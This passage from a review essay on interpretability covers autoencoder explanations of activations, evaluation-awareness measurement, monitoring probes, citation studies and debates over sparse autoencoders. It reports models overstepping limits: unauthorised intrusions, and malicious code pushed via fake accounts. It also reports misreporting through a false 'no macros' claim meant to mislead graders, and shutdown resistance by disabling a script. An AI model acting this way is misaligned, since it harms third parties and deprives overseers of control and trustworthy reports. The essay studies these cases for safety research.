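4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the true activation as the target. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser, giving higher rewards to explanations that lead to a smaller reconstruction error.

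This loss doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In early experiments, some of the verbalisers did start to produce garbled text while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model. This gave an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check for a private code, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

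However, the summaries may have introduced their own bias. The researchers prompted Claude to write them by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in the text. An NLA therefore starts out tending to produce plausible accounts of a model's thoughts, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### What NLAs revealed

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. In one run, the model did not blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

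To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and produced an explanation for each token. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any of its explanations referred to a test. By this measure, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test in them. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations.

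The comparison with real conversations is essential because the rule is sensitive to false alarms. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as test-aware. As expected, the measure rose when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards awareness of tests and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts from 11 tests to sound more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

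These checks make it likely that NLAs detect something related to evaluation awareness, but the percentages are still not reliable estimates of how often the model recognises a test. On the blackmail test, NLAs detected awareness less often than the model mentioned it openly, and they missed it even in explanations of tokens right next to an open remark. Some of the explanations for SWE-bench described only a match with the benchmark's format, which a model can recognise without behaving any differently. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions, and acknowledge that linear probes or asking the model afterwards might also work.

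NLAs also helped find a fault in training. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after a prompt that mentioned vodka. The word was probably not the cause, because the NLA explanations referred to Russian before it appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each involving a different language, the explanations referred to the language of the answer well before the model used it.

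The researchers suspected that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is one of the clearest cases of interpretability helping a developer, because the explanation led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check without the NLA. It's less clear how much time the NLA saved. A program that compares the language of each prompt with the language of its answer would have found the same examples, if someone had thought to run it.

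In another case, an NLA helped researchers distinguish a mistake from deception. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the calculator disagreed. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that it had noticed the discrepancy, not planned to hide it. They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model used the calculator, and it outweighed the feature for the calculator's result.

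Motives are harder to confirm. During training, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had to complete a programming task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The NLA explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. Anyone reading the code could have found the macro and the false statement. The NLA added a claim about why the model wrote the false statement, which could not be checked directly.

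NLA explanations often contain invented claims. One included a quotation about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more likely to be true. Training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims. The researchers could measure this rate only for claims about the text, because there is no record of the model's thoughts to check other claims against. They therefore use NLAs mainly to generate hypotheses, which they try to confirm by other methods.

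### Investigating real incidents

In 2026, developers began to investigate harm that their models had caused, or nearly caused, outside tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

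Anthropic found these cases without interpretability. It searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Interpretability might help more with explaining why a model acted as it did. A model that attacks a real company because it misidentifies the company as simulated has a different problem from one that correctly identifies the company as real and attacks anyway.

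The same question arose after an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code.

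Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by building simulated copies of the test, reading the model's reasoning and asking it questions. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Studying the model's behaviour was enough to show that its stated belief poorly explained its actions.

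That left open what the model had recognised when it acted. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has put considerable effort into investigating these incidents because understanding them often depends on answering this kind of question. But researchers still disagree about some of the answers. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Researchers faced much the same question with Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier.

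### Monitoring and deployed probes

Investigators can spend days on one transcript, but a monitor has to cover millions, which rules out using NLAs on everything. An NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens.

Running a trained SAE takes much less compute than training one. *Section 4b*, from a set of published notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts during training and used SAE features related to deception, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, describes an episode in which features for backdoors and malicious software were active while an early version of the model used a technical trick. The model itself called the trick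 "sneaky", so a monitor that read only the text could also have flagged this episode.

Linear probes require even less computation, because they reuse activations that the model already computes. If a layer's activation has 5,000 numbers, a probe adds about 5,000 multiplications per token, while a separate classifier with a billion weights needs about a billion. Google uses probes in deployed versions of Gemini to detect misuse, and Anthropic uses them together with other classifiers to block dangerous requests to Claude. Google's researchers found that probes that worked on short prompts could fail on long ones, so a probe that does well in a study may still need substantial work before deployment.

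These safeguards are probably the most routine practical use of model internals. They are weaker evidence that interpretability helps people understand models, because a probe can block a dangerous request without anyone knowing what the direction it uses represents.

### When written reasoning is enough

Reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer is often the simplest way to find out why it did something. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even after the researchers had explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

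Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it resisted shutdown because it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, though its behavior looked like self-preservation. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and Gemini then complied every time. They had started with the easiest method because applying interpretability tools to such a large model would have been expensive, and they stopped there because it worked.

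The result is convincing because the researchers correctly predicted what the new prompt would do, but it doesn't show that every case of shutdown resistance has the same cause. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

This approach also requires the model to write down the reasoning that matters, and newer models seem to do this less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

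A simplified example shows why greater ability can have this effect. Suppose a problem takes 12 steps and a model can do only four each time it produces a token. It has to write down its intermediate results at least twice, and a monitor can read them. A model that can do all 12 steps before producing a token doesn't need to write down any intermediate results. They still exist in its activations, so a method that reads activations could in principle recover them.

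Internal methods therefore become more valuable as written reasoning becomes less informative, but they don't become more accurate. An NLA that gives made-up details today will still do so when there is no written reasoning to check them against, and they may then be harder to notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that a model may hold some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, in a form that an NLA can't put into words.

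### How much these cases prove

The main strength of these cases is that the problems were real. Nobody had planted the language fault in Opus 4.6 or the attacks by Mythos 5 as a test, and a wrong answer could have affected a model that many people use.

The main weakness of these uses is that they seldom had a control condition. The random directions in the Sonnet 4.5 audit tested whether the steering worked for the reason the researchers thought, but not whether interpretability was the best way to deal with a model that recognises tests. To find that out, Anthropic could have given a second team the same amount of time to write more realistic tests. A second team could also have looked for the cause of the language fault without an NLA. A developer in a hurry has little reason to solve the same problem twice, but without the comparison it's hard to know how much the tools helped.

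Developers also choose which cases to publish, and successful investigations make better stories than failed ones. Sometimes they have good reasons to leave things out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organisations' systems, but this makes the account harder for others to check.

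Few outsiders can repeat the work, because they don't have access to the models' internals, and they may get different results even when using the model through Anthropic's public service. In one NLA experiment, Opus 4.6 had instructions saying it would be rewarded for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited an NLA explanation to say that even numbers would be penalised, turned the edit into a steering direction, and got many more odd numbers than with a random direction. This test was better controlled than most, but the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public service.

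Anthropic has released its NLA code and trained NLAs for several open models, so others can test the method, though not the claims about Claude. Outside review can also improve a developer's own investigation. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. While gathering transcripts to share with the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some, and it then found the fourth case.

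## What papers, citations and reviews show about incentives

Developers preparing to release a model have little time to compare interpretability tools with simpler methods. Researchers have more time, but Sharkey and colleagues noted in 2025 that few studies had attempted such comparisons. A popular explanation is that the research system rewards people for refining methods and gives them little reason to find out whether the methods are useful. Several groups have gathered evidence on this explanation by counting citations, surveying researchers and sorting papers by their claims.

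### Who cites interpretability research, and why

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) examined the common complaint that interpretability research has little effect on how people build language models. They collected every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences in natural language processing (NLP), then added the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them, for a total of 185,384. The conferences had sorted their papers by subject, and the researchers used a classifier to predict the subject of the rest. In spring 2024 they also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

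People outside the field cite interpretability research. Among papers that the conferences themselves had sorted by subject, papers on interpretability and analysis received 2,283 citations, 63% of them from papers on other subjects. Such papers made up 11.2% of the references in work on large language models, but only 1.3% in work on sentiment analysis (detecting whether a text is positive or negative).

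Most of these citations don't indicate that the cited work changed how anyone built AI systems. Researchers usually cited the leading interpretability papers as background, but cited the leading papers on other subjects mainly for their methods. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to a label that the search engine Semantic Scholar attaches to citations.

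Mosbach and colleagues also found evidence against the complaint. They read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from outside the field, each strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and found that over a third of the 456 proposed new methods. But the category they studied includes any work that analyses how models behave. One of their examples of influence is a set of methods for reducing bias that cite datasets of stereotypes, which people can build and use without looking inside a model. The conference papers in the study also stop in 2023, when researchers had only just begun to apply SAEs to language models, so the study provides almost no evidence about SAEs.

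Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) summarise the result more negatively in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, writing that most citations do not credit interpretability with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. The 2024 study didn't count such changes directly, but other parts of it suggest the same. Fewer of the influenced papers were about pretraining and new architectures than about bias and reasoning. In the survey, 31% of respondents thought interpretability was not important for engineering large language models, the most negative response among the five areas they rated.

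The survey was otherwise favourable. All but five of the 138 respondents called the research important, and most thought progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without it, though not impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did, perhaps because they knew the average paper as well as the famous ones. One respondent objected that the questions covered only whether the research was useful, not whether it was the best use of limited time and money. The criticism is fair and also applies to an SAE study with no baseline.

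Interpretability research can also influence work that never cites it. Among survey respondents who did not work on interpretability, 65% said it had changed their view of what models can and can't do, and 60% said it had given them research ideas. A changed view can affect a design decision that nobody traces back to a paper, and an engineer at a company may never publish that decision. The survey doesn't show how often this happens in industry, because most respondents were academics and only one described their job as NLP practitioner.

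### What the papers contain

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) later looked at the contents of papers instead of their citations. For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, they collected 617 papers on explaining AI models from six leading machine learning conferences held between 2023 and 2025. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed, then checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22.

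| What the paper claims to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Demonstrate a concrete practical effect | 76% |
| Compare itself with existing interpretability methods | 74% |
| Test whether explanations are faithful to the model | 56% |
| Propose a new metric | 17% |
| Run a study with human users | 11% |

The first row fits the idea that the field rewards new methods. The second row fits less well, because three quarters of the papers claimed the kind of practical result that researchers supposedly have no reason to produce. However, the question was broad enough to include unchecked claims and effects such as debugging a model or finding a spurious correlation. None of the 20 questions asked whether the paper compared its method with one from outside interpretability, such as a prompt. A paper showing that an SAE unit could help debug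 a model would therefore count, even if a keyword search worked better.

From these counts, the typical paper seems to include some demonstration of use, but it may not compare its method with a strong alternative from outside interpretability. Orgad and colleagues call it "grading on a curve" when researchers compare interpretability methods only with each other. AxBench would have favoured SAEs at steering if it had compared them only with linear probes, but prompting easily beat both.

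Studies with human users are even rarer in a larger sample. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 with a human study, or 0.7%. This is far below the 11% in the smaller sample, probably because they covered a much wider literature and looked only at papers containing certain terms for human involvement. Neither figure measures practical testing in general, because researchers need human participants to test whether an explanation helps a doctor, but not to test unlearning or the detection of harmful requests.

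### The workshop reviews

In 2025, the machine learning conference ICML hosted a workshop on actionable interpretability, which roughly means research whose findings lead to decisions outside the field. Orgad and colleagues report that for 21.8% of submissions, at least one reviewer said the work was not actionable enough.

One reviewer was enough to flag a paper, which may help explain why more than a fifth were flagged, a share that seems high for a workshop that had asked for exactly this kind of work. If three reviewers read each submission and each independently flagged 8% of what they read, about 22% of submissions would get at least one flag ($1 - 0.92^3 \approx 0.22$). There is also no matching figure from an ordinary conference, so the number can't show whether interpretability is worse in this respect than other fields.

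Orgad and colleagues give several reasons for interpretability's limited impact. Reviewers accept papers just for introducing a new method, and they may dismiss applications as "merely engineering". Researchers compare interpretability methods only with each other. They often work with small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single token, and the findings may not carry over to realistic use. People outside the field lack the expertise to use the methods, and most methods need access to a model's weights, which the companies with the most powerful models usually keep private. Good evidence, including AxBench, supports the claim about weak comparisons, but Orgad and colleagues only argue for their claims about reviewers and offer no data on how applied papers fare.

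### The incentive account, step by step

Put together, these complaints suggest a causal story with four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. **A technical metric is cheap and always gives a result.** This is true almost by definition. Training an SAE already involves computing its reconstruction error, so every new design gets a score, whether or not anyone can use it.
2. **A small gain on the metric makes a paper.** There is partial evidence for this. Karvonen and colleagues found that most work on improving SAEs relied mainly on reconstruction at a given sparsity, and many of those papers reached publication. But published papers can't show what reviewers reward, because the rejected ones are missing.
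3. **A practical test costs more and may fail.** The risk of failure is well documented, since SAEs lost to simpler methods in most of the early comparisons. The cost varies a lot. A study with human users or an auditing game is expensive, but a comparison with a prompt or a linear probe costs very little.
4. **Effort therefore follows the metric.** This is conjecture. The pattern of published work fits it, but none of these studies asked researchers why they had chosen to improve a metric instead of testing a use.

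The second step would be fairly easy to check. The conference ICLR makes its reviews public, and Jung, Pyeon and Heo used them to study more than 28,000 submissions in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025). They found that acceptance correlated with several things besides novelty, including clear writing and early submission. They did not compare interpretability papers that include a practical test with those that don't, but someone could do so with the same records. There are at least some counterexamples, since ICML accepted both the critique by Moshkovitz and colleagues and the study in which Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with partly random ones. Still, researchers may find it easier to publish evidence that other people's methods fail than evidence that their own do.

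Companies did much of the work, which is a bigger problem for this explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put considerable effort into SAEs, and their researchers presumably depend less on conference acceptances than doctoral students do. Mosbach and colleagues point out that a vast amount of mechanistic interpretability research has appeared in blog posts and forum articles, which don't need conference reviewers' approval. These teams also spent years improving technical metrics, and reviewers can hardly be the main reason.

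One simpler reason is that anyone designing an SAE needs a quick metric for choosing between versions, regardless of employer. Another is that many researchers sincerely thought they had to find the right parts of a model before working on applications, as Olah's 2023 plan proposed. They saw better reconstruction as a step in that strategy. The strategy may have been mistaken, but changing how conferences review papers would not have corrected it.

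Interpretability is not unusual in pursuing scores. Orgad and colleagues contrast it with mainstream machine learning, where a new method has to show gains on established benchmarks. But *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey, found that 88% of respondents who took a side thought their field focused too much on benchmark performance. The fields differ in what their scores measure. A translation benchmark can be a poor guide to good translation, but it does require a model to translate, whereas measuring an SAE's reconstruction error doesn't involve any of the tasks people want SAEs for.

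### Rival explanations

The explanation may simply be that the field is young. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that Web of Science listed 3 publications with the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on the topic at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still described the field's scope and standards as evolving. The timing of the SAE research fits this explanation well. Researchers first applied SAEs, the field's main tool, to language models in 2023, and proper testing began just two years later, with AxBench, SAEBench and the 113-dataset probing study in 2025.

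The field's youth is a weaker explanation for the problems of interpretability as a whole. Researchers were making saliency maps before the 2018 sanity checks, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite calls for evaluation on real tasks that go back to 2017. In the 2022 survey, half of the respondents who took a side thought that most research on building explainable models in the previous five years was on the wrong track. If the same weakness has lasted through several generations of methods, it may not go away just because the field matures.

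Another possibility is that the problem is hard, which best explains the results of the tests that researchers did run. The DeepMind team wanted SAEs to succeed at detecting harmful intent, but a linear probe did better. Incentives can explain why few people ran such tests, but not why SAEs did badly in them.

The two explanations could be connected, because a method may do badly at a task because few people have worked on it. Unlearning is a possible example. Muhamed and colleagues got a good result within six months of a discouraging first one, though perhaps not because of the SAE. If more researchers had worked on practical tasks from the start, some of the other failures might also have been temporary.

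Finally, useful methods may exist that people can't or don't adopt. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, used a language model to sort 2,009 papers on interpreting natural language processing (NLP) models. Explanations of a model's internal components were about five times as common within NLP as in other fields. They think people outside NLP care less about how a model works internally. A doctor, for example, usually wants to know why a model made a prediction about one patient rather than what its neurons represent.

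Convenience also affects which methods people choose. Researchers in other fields often chose LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of the input affected the output. Calderon and Reichart attribute this largely to the methods' easy-to-use software. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 users of explanation methods and found that about 53% had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. About 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 38% had trouble fitting the method into their existing work. Most still said the method had helped, although people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer. Only four of the 34 had used mechanistic interpretability.

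Ease of use can outweigh doubts about accuracy. Calderon and Reichart found that nearly half of recent papers outside NLP that used large language models relied on explanations written in ordinary language, often by the model itself. Such explanations spread quickly because anyone can ask for one, though researchers still dispute whether they describe what the model actually did.

Lack of access and expertise probably keeps many outsiders from using interpretability, but it can't explain the choices of Google and Anthropic, which can read every activation in their own models and employ some of the field's leading researchers. The internal method both companies routinely use is the linear probe, and Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority after testing SAEs against linear probes.

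## Retrospectives by research teams and critics

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has twice explained its decision to cut back on SAEs. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., March 2025) gave the first explanation and also described the harmful-intent experiment. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025) gave a broader and more self-critical account. Anthropic's team and several individual researchers have looked back on the same years, and they disagree about what went wrong. These retrospectives record what people expected from a method and why they changed their minds, which papers usually leave out. They also mix observations with conclusions, and a reader can accept the observations and still doubt the conclusions.

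### What Google DeepMind learned from its SAE work

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping that they could turn any activation into a readable description. In the first six months after Bricken and colleagues published their results in October 2023, the team learned little, by its own account, about whether this was possible. SAEs still worked on much larger models, and the team found designs that reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity. But it didn't know how to interpret the improvement, because zero error was unrealistic and it couldn't say how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

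The team learned far more from practical tasks, because its predictions about them could fail. It had predicted that a detector built from a few readable units would generalise better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Results on unlearning were also poor. The team says that in 2024 it would "certainly have predicted" that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract idea such as evaluation awareness, but in the Sonnet 4.5 audit SAEs had no clear advantage over directions computed from pairs of prompts.

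The team's decision to cut SAE work depended partly on an assumption that Smith and colleagues state openly. They assume that if SAEs are eventually going to help with ambitious goals, such as recognising a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, they should already make something new possible today. Several failures on ordinary tasks are a bad sign if this assumption is right, but otherwise they may show only that the method is unfinished.

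Marks disagreed with the team about what the probing experiment tested but shared this assumption. In the discussion under the March post, Marks wrote that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. People who want a complete list of a model's features have less reason to agree, because a list with gaps can't rule anything out. Marks thought these people had the most reason to reconsider SAEs, since their plans required far more accuracy than SAEs had achieved.

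The team was confident that SAEs were not a "magic bullet", thought they were unlikely to transform the field soon and might never do so, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It also admitted that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, and took Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful sign because a fairly small change to the training had reduced feature absorption. The December account also mentions a counterexample by Nguyen and colleagues, whose study found that SAEs seemed to make better detectors of personal information, though not when the text was only in English.

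The evidence for the failures is strong, but the forecast is much less certain. The claim of overinvestment is the hardest to assess because it depends on what the same researchers would otherwise have done.

The team still considered SAEs a powerful way to discover things that nobody had specified in advance. Its best example is a set of SAE units that indicate whether a model knows facts about the person or thing in a question. Researchers found these units with a search that made no reference to refusing to answer, yet steering with them affected whether the model said it didn't know. That is more impressive than finding a direction that changes the answer, because many directions will do that. The team's other examples were the hidden motive in the auditing game and signs that models plan ahead, although the planning result came from a related method. When researchers already know what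 they want to study, the team recommended collecting a dataset for it instead of using SAEs.

If an SAE's units aren't the model's true concepts anyway, a somewhat worse SAE that takes far less computation to train may be preferable. Smith and colleagues suggested research on such SAEs, and on the specific faults that limit SAEs in practical tasks. They themselves moved on to comparing models before and after training, studying models that others had trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason in writing before they answer.

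By December 2025 the team had gone further and given up near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It argued that the field's useful results had all come from very incomplete understanding. The team suggests that networks contain some readable structure, which accounts for the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. Researchers have made progress on the readable structure but little on the messy rules. The team offers this as an interpretation and says that its change of direction doesn't depend on it. It doesn't rule out near-complete reverse-engineering succeeding with more time, and its members disagree about how much effort basic research should get.

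### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

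DeepMind's team emphasised disappointing results, whereas Lindsey's first reasons concern what developers need. Developers want to understand misbehaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect a model's alignment. Models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and several have caused real incidents that need explaining. From these observations, Lindsey infers that reading a model's output may become a worse way to catch problems. This seems likely but isn't certain, since developers could also train models to reason more openly.

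The team still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training, but it now describes their thinking at several levels of abstraction instead of relying on one complete breakdown into parts. This is a smaller break with the past than it may sound, because tools from the earlier programme have remained useful. An SAE helped to show that evaluation awareness had grown during Sonnet 4.5's training, and an attribution graph supported the explanation of the rigged calculator.

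The two labs therefore agree more about what to do next than about how earlier work went. Lindsey's reasons would justify the change even if breaking models into parts had gone well, since a team may stop successful work when something more urgent comes up.

The choice of time limit also matters. An 18-month limit set in October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published their SAEs, would have run out in April 2025. That was one month after Marks, Treutlein and colleagues reported the auditing game in which SAEs helped, and about five months before the Sonnet 4.5 audit. With a one-year limit, SAEs would have produced almost no practical results in time.

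### The argument that neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the early circuits research and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes both labs' assumption that SAEs were at least aimed at a real problem. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that its author and other researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. If so, they spent years building tools to untangle networks that did not need it.

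Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the same study they described a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons so that later layers could read it back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only circuit of this kind they had shown, and Cammarata never saw another and knows of none published since.

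Cammarata also gives a simpler explanation for the neuron for cats and cars, saying that it responds to a V shape they have in common, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

One misread circuit is not enough to refute superposition, which also had support from toy models and from the many unreadable neurons in language models. Retraining the classifier produced more persuasive evidence. In the original, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same, added newer design features that help deep layers learn, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

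Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If having too few neurons forces unrelated features to share them, smaller networks should have more neurons with several unrelated meanings each. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds of car. This tests the hypothesis, at least for image models of this type.

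Whether a neuron has a single meaning depends on what counts as one concept. People are good at finding something two pictures have in common, and a reader who accepts "a V shape" as the shared meaning of cats and cars could probably find one for many other pairs. Cammarata's answer is to watch neurons develop during training. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings. Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalisation and thinks it explains most neurons that still seem to have several meanings.

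For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs because a tool used only the preceding text. The neuron often activated when the next word was "boat".

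The 90% depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations the researcher includes, and Cammarata warns against reading it as a precise score.

### Testing the claim on language models

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests more specific claims. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. At each layer, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

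In a rough rule from early research on scaling, loss falls with the 0.05 power of training compute, so the pruned model would predict text about as well as one trained with $1.029^{-20} \approx 56\%$ as much compute. For GPT-4 with an SAE's reconstruction inserted, the equivalent figure was 10%. The comparison is crude, since the models differ and pruning keeps far more units active than an SAE does, but it suggests that the strongest neurons preserve much of what the model does.

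Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested what a language model could do with it:

- It could tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It could simulate strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the damage from deleting the neuron, measured against the most that any simulation could have undone.
- It could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

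Random text makes the first test fairly easy, because even a description that is much too broad would pass. The other two are more demanding, but the simulation covers only strong activations, so its importance depends on the pruning result, which suggests that weak activations matter little.

That result came from a single model, and the researchers did not prune its shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts the router chooses. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a follow-up on 23 open models, found that counting the shared expert's neurons raises the proportion of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% of them is enough to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%.

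The follow-up held the rise in loss at 2.9% for every model and measured how many neurons each needed per token. Seventeen of the 23 models were dense, meaning that they have no router and use the whole network for every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for instance, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed went up:

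| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This weakens the case for ignoring weak activations in dense models, though it does not show that the neurons are hard to interpret. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim directly. The follow-up also found that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not run that check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

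Even if every neuron were readable, researchers would still need a way to find the few that matter for a particular question. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the count is 286,000 neurons per token, or about 4,600 per layer, whereas an SAE at one layer typically has between 20 and 200 active units. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, however good each description is.

Readable neurons would also leave superposition in place elsewhere in the model. Each neuron $i$ adds its activation $a_i$, multiplied by a fixed vector $w_i$, to a running total that later layers read:

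$$h' = h + \sum_i a_i w_i$$

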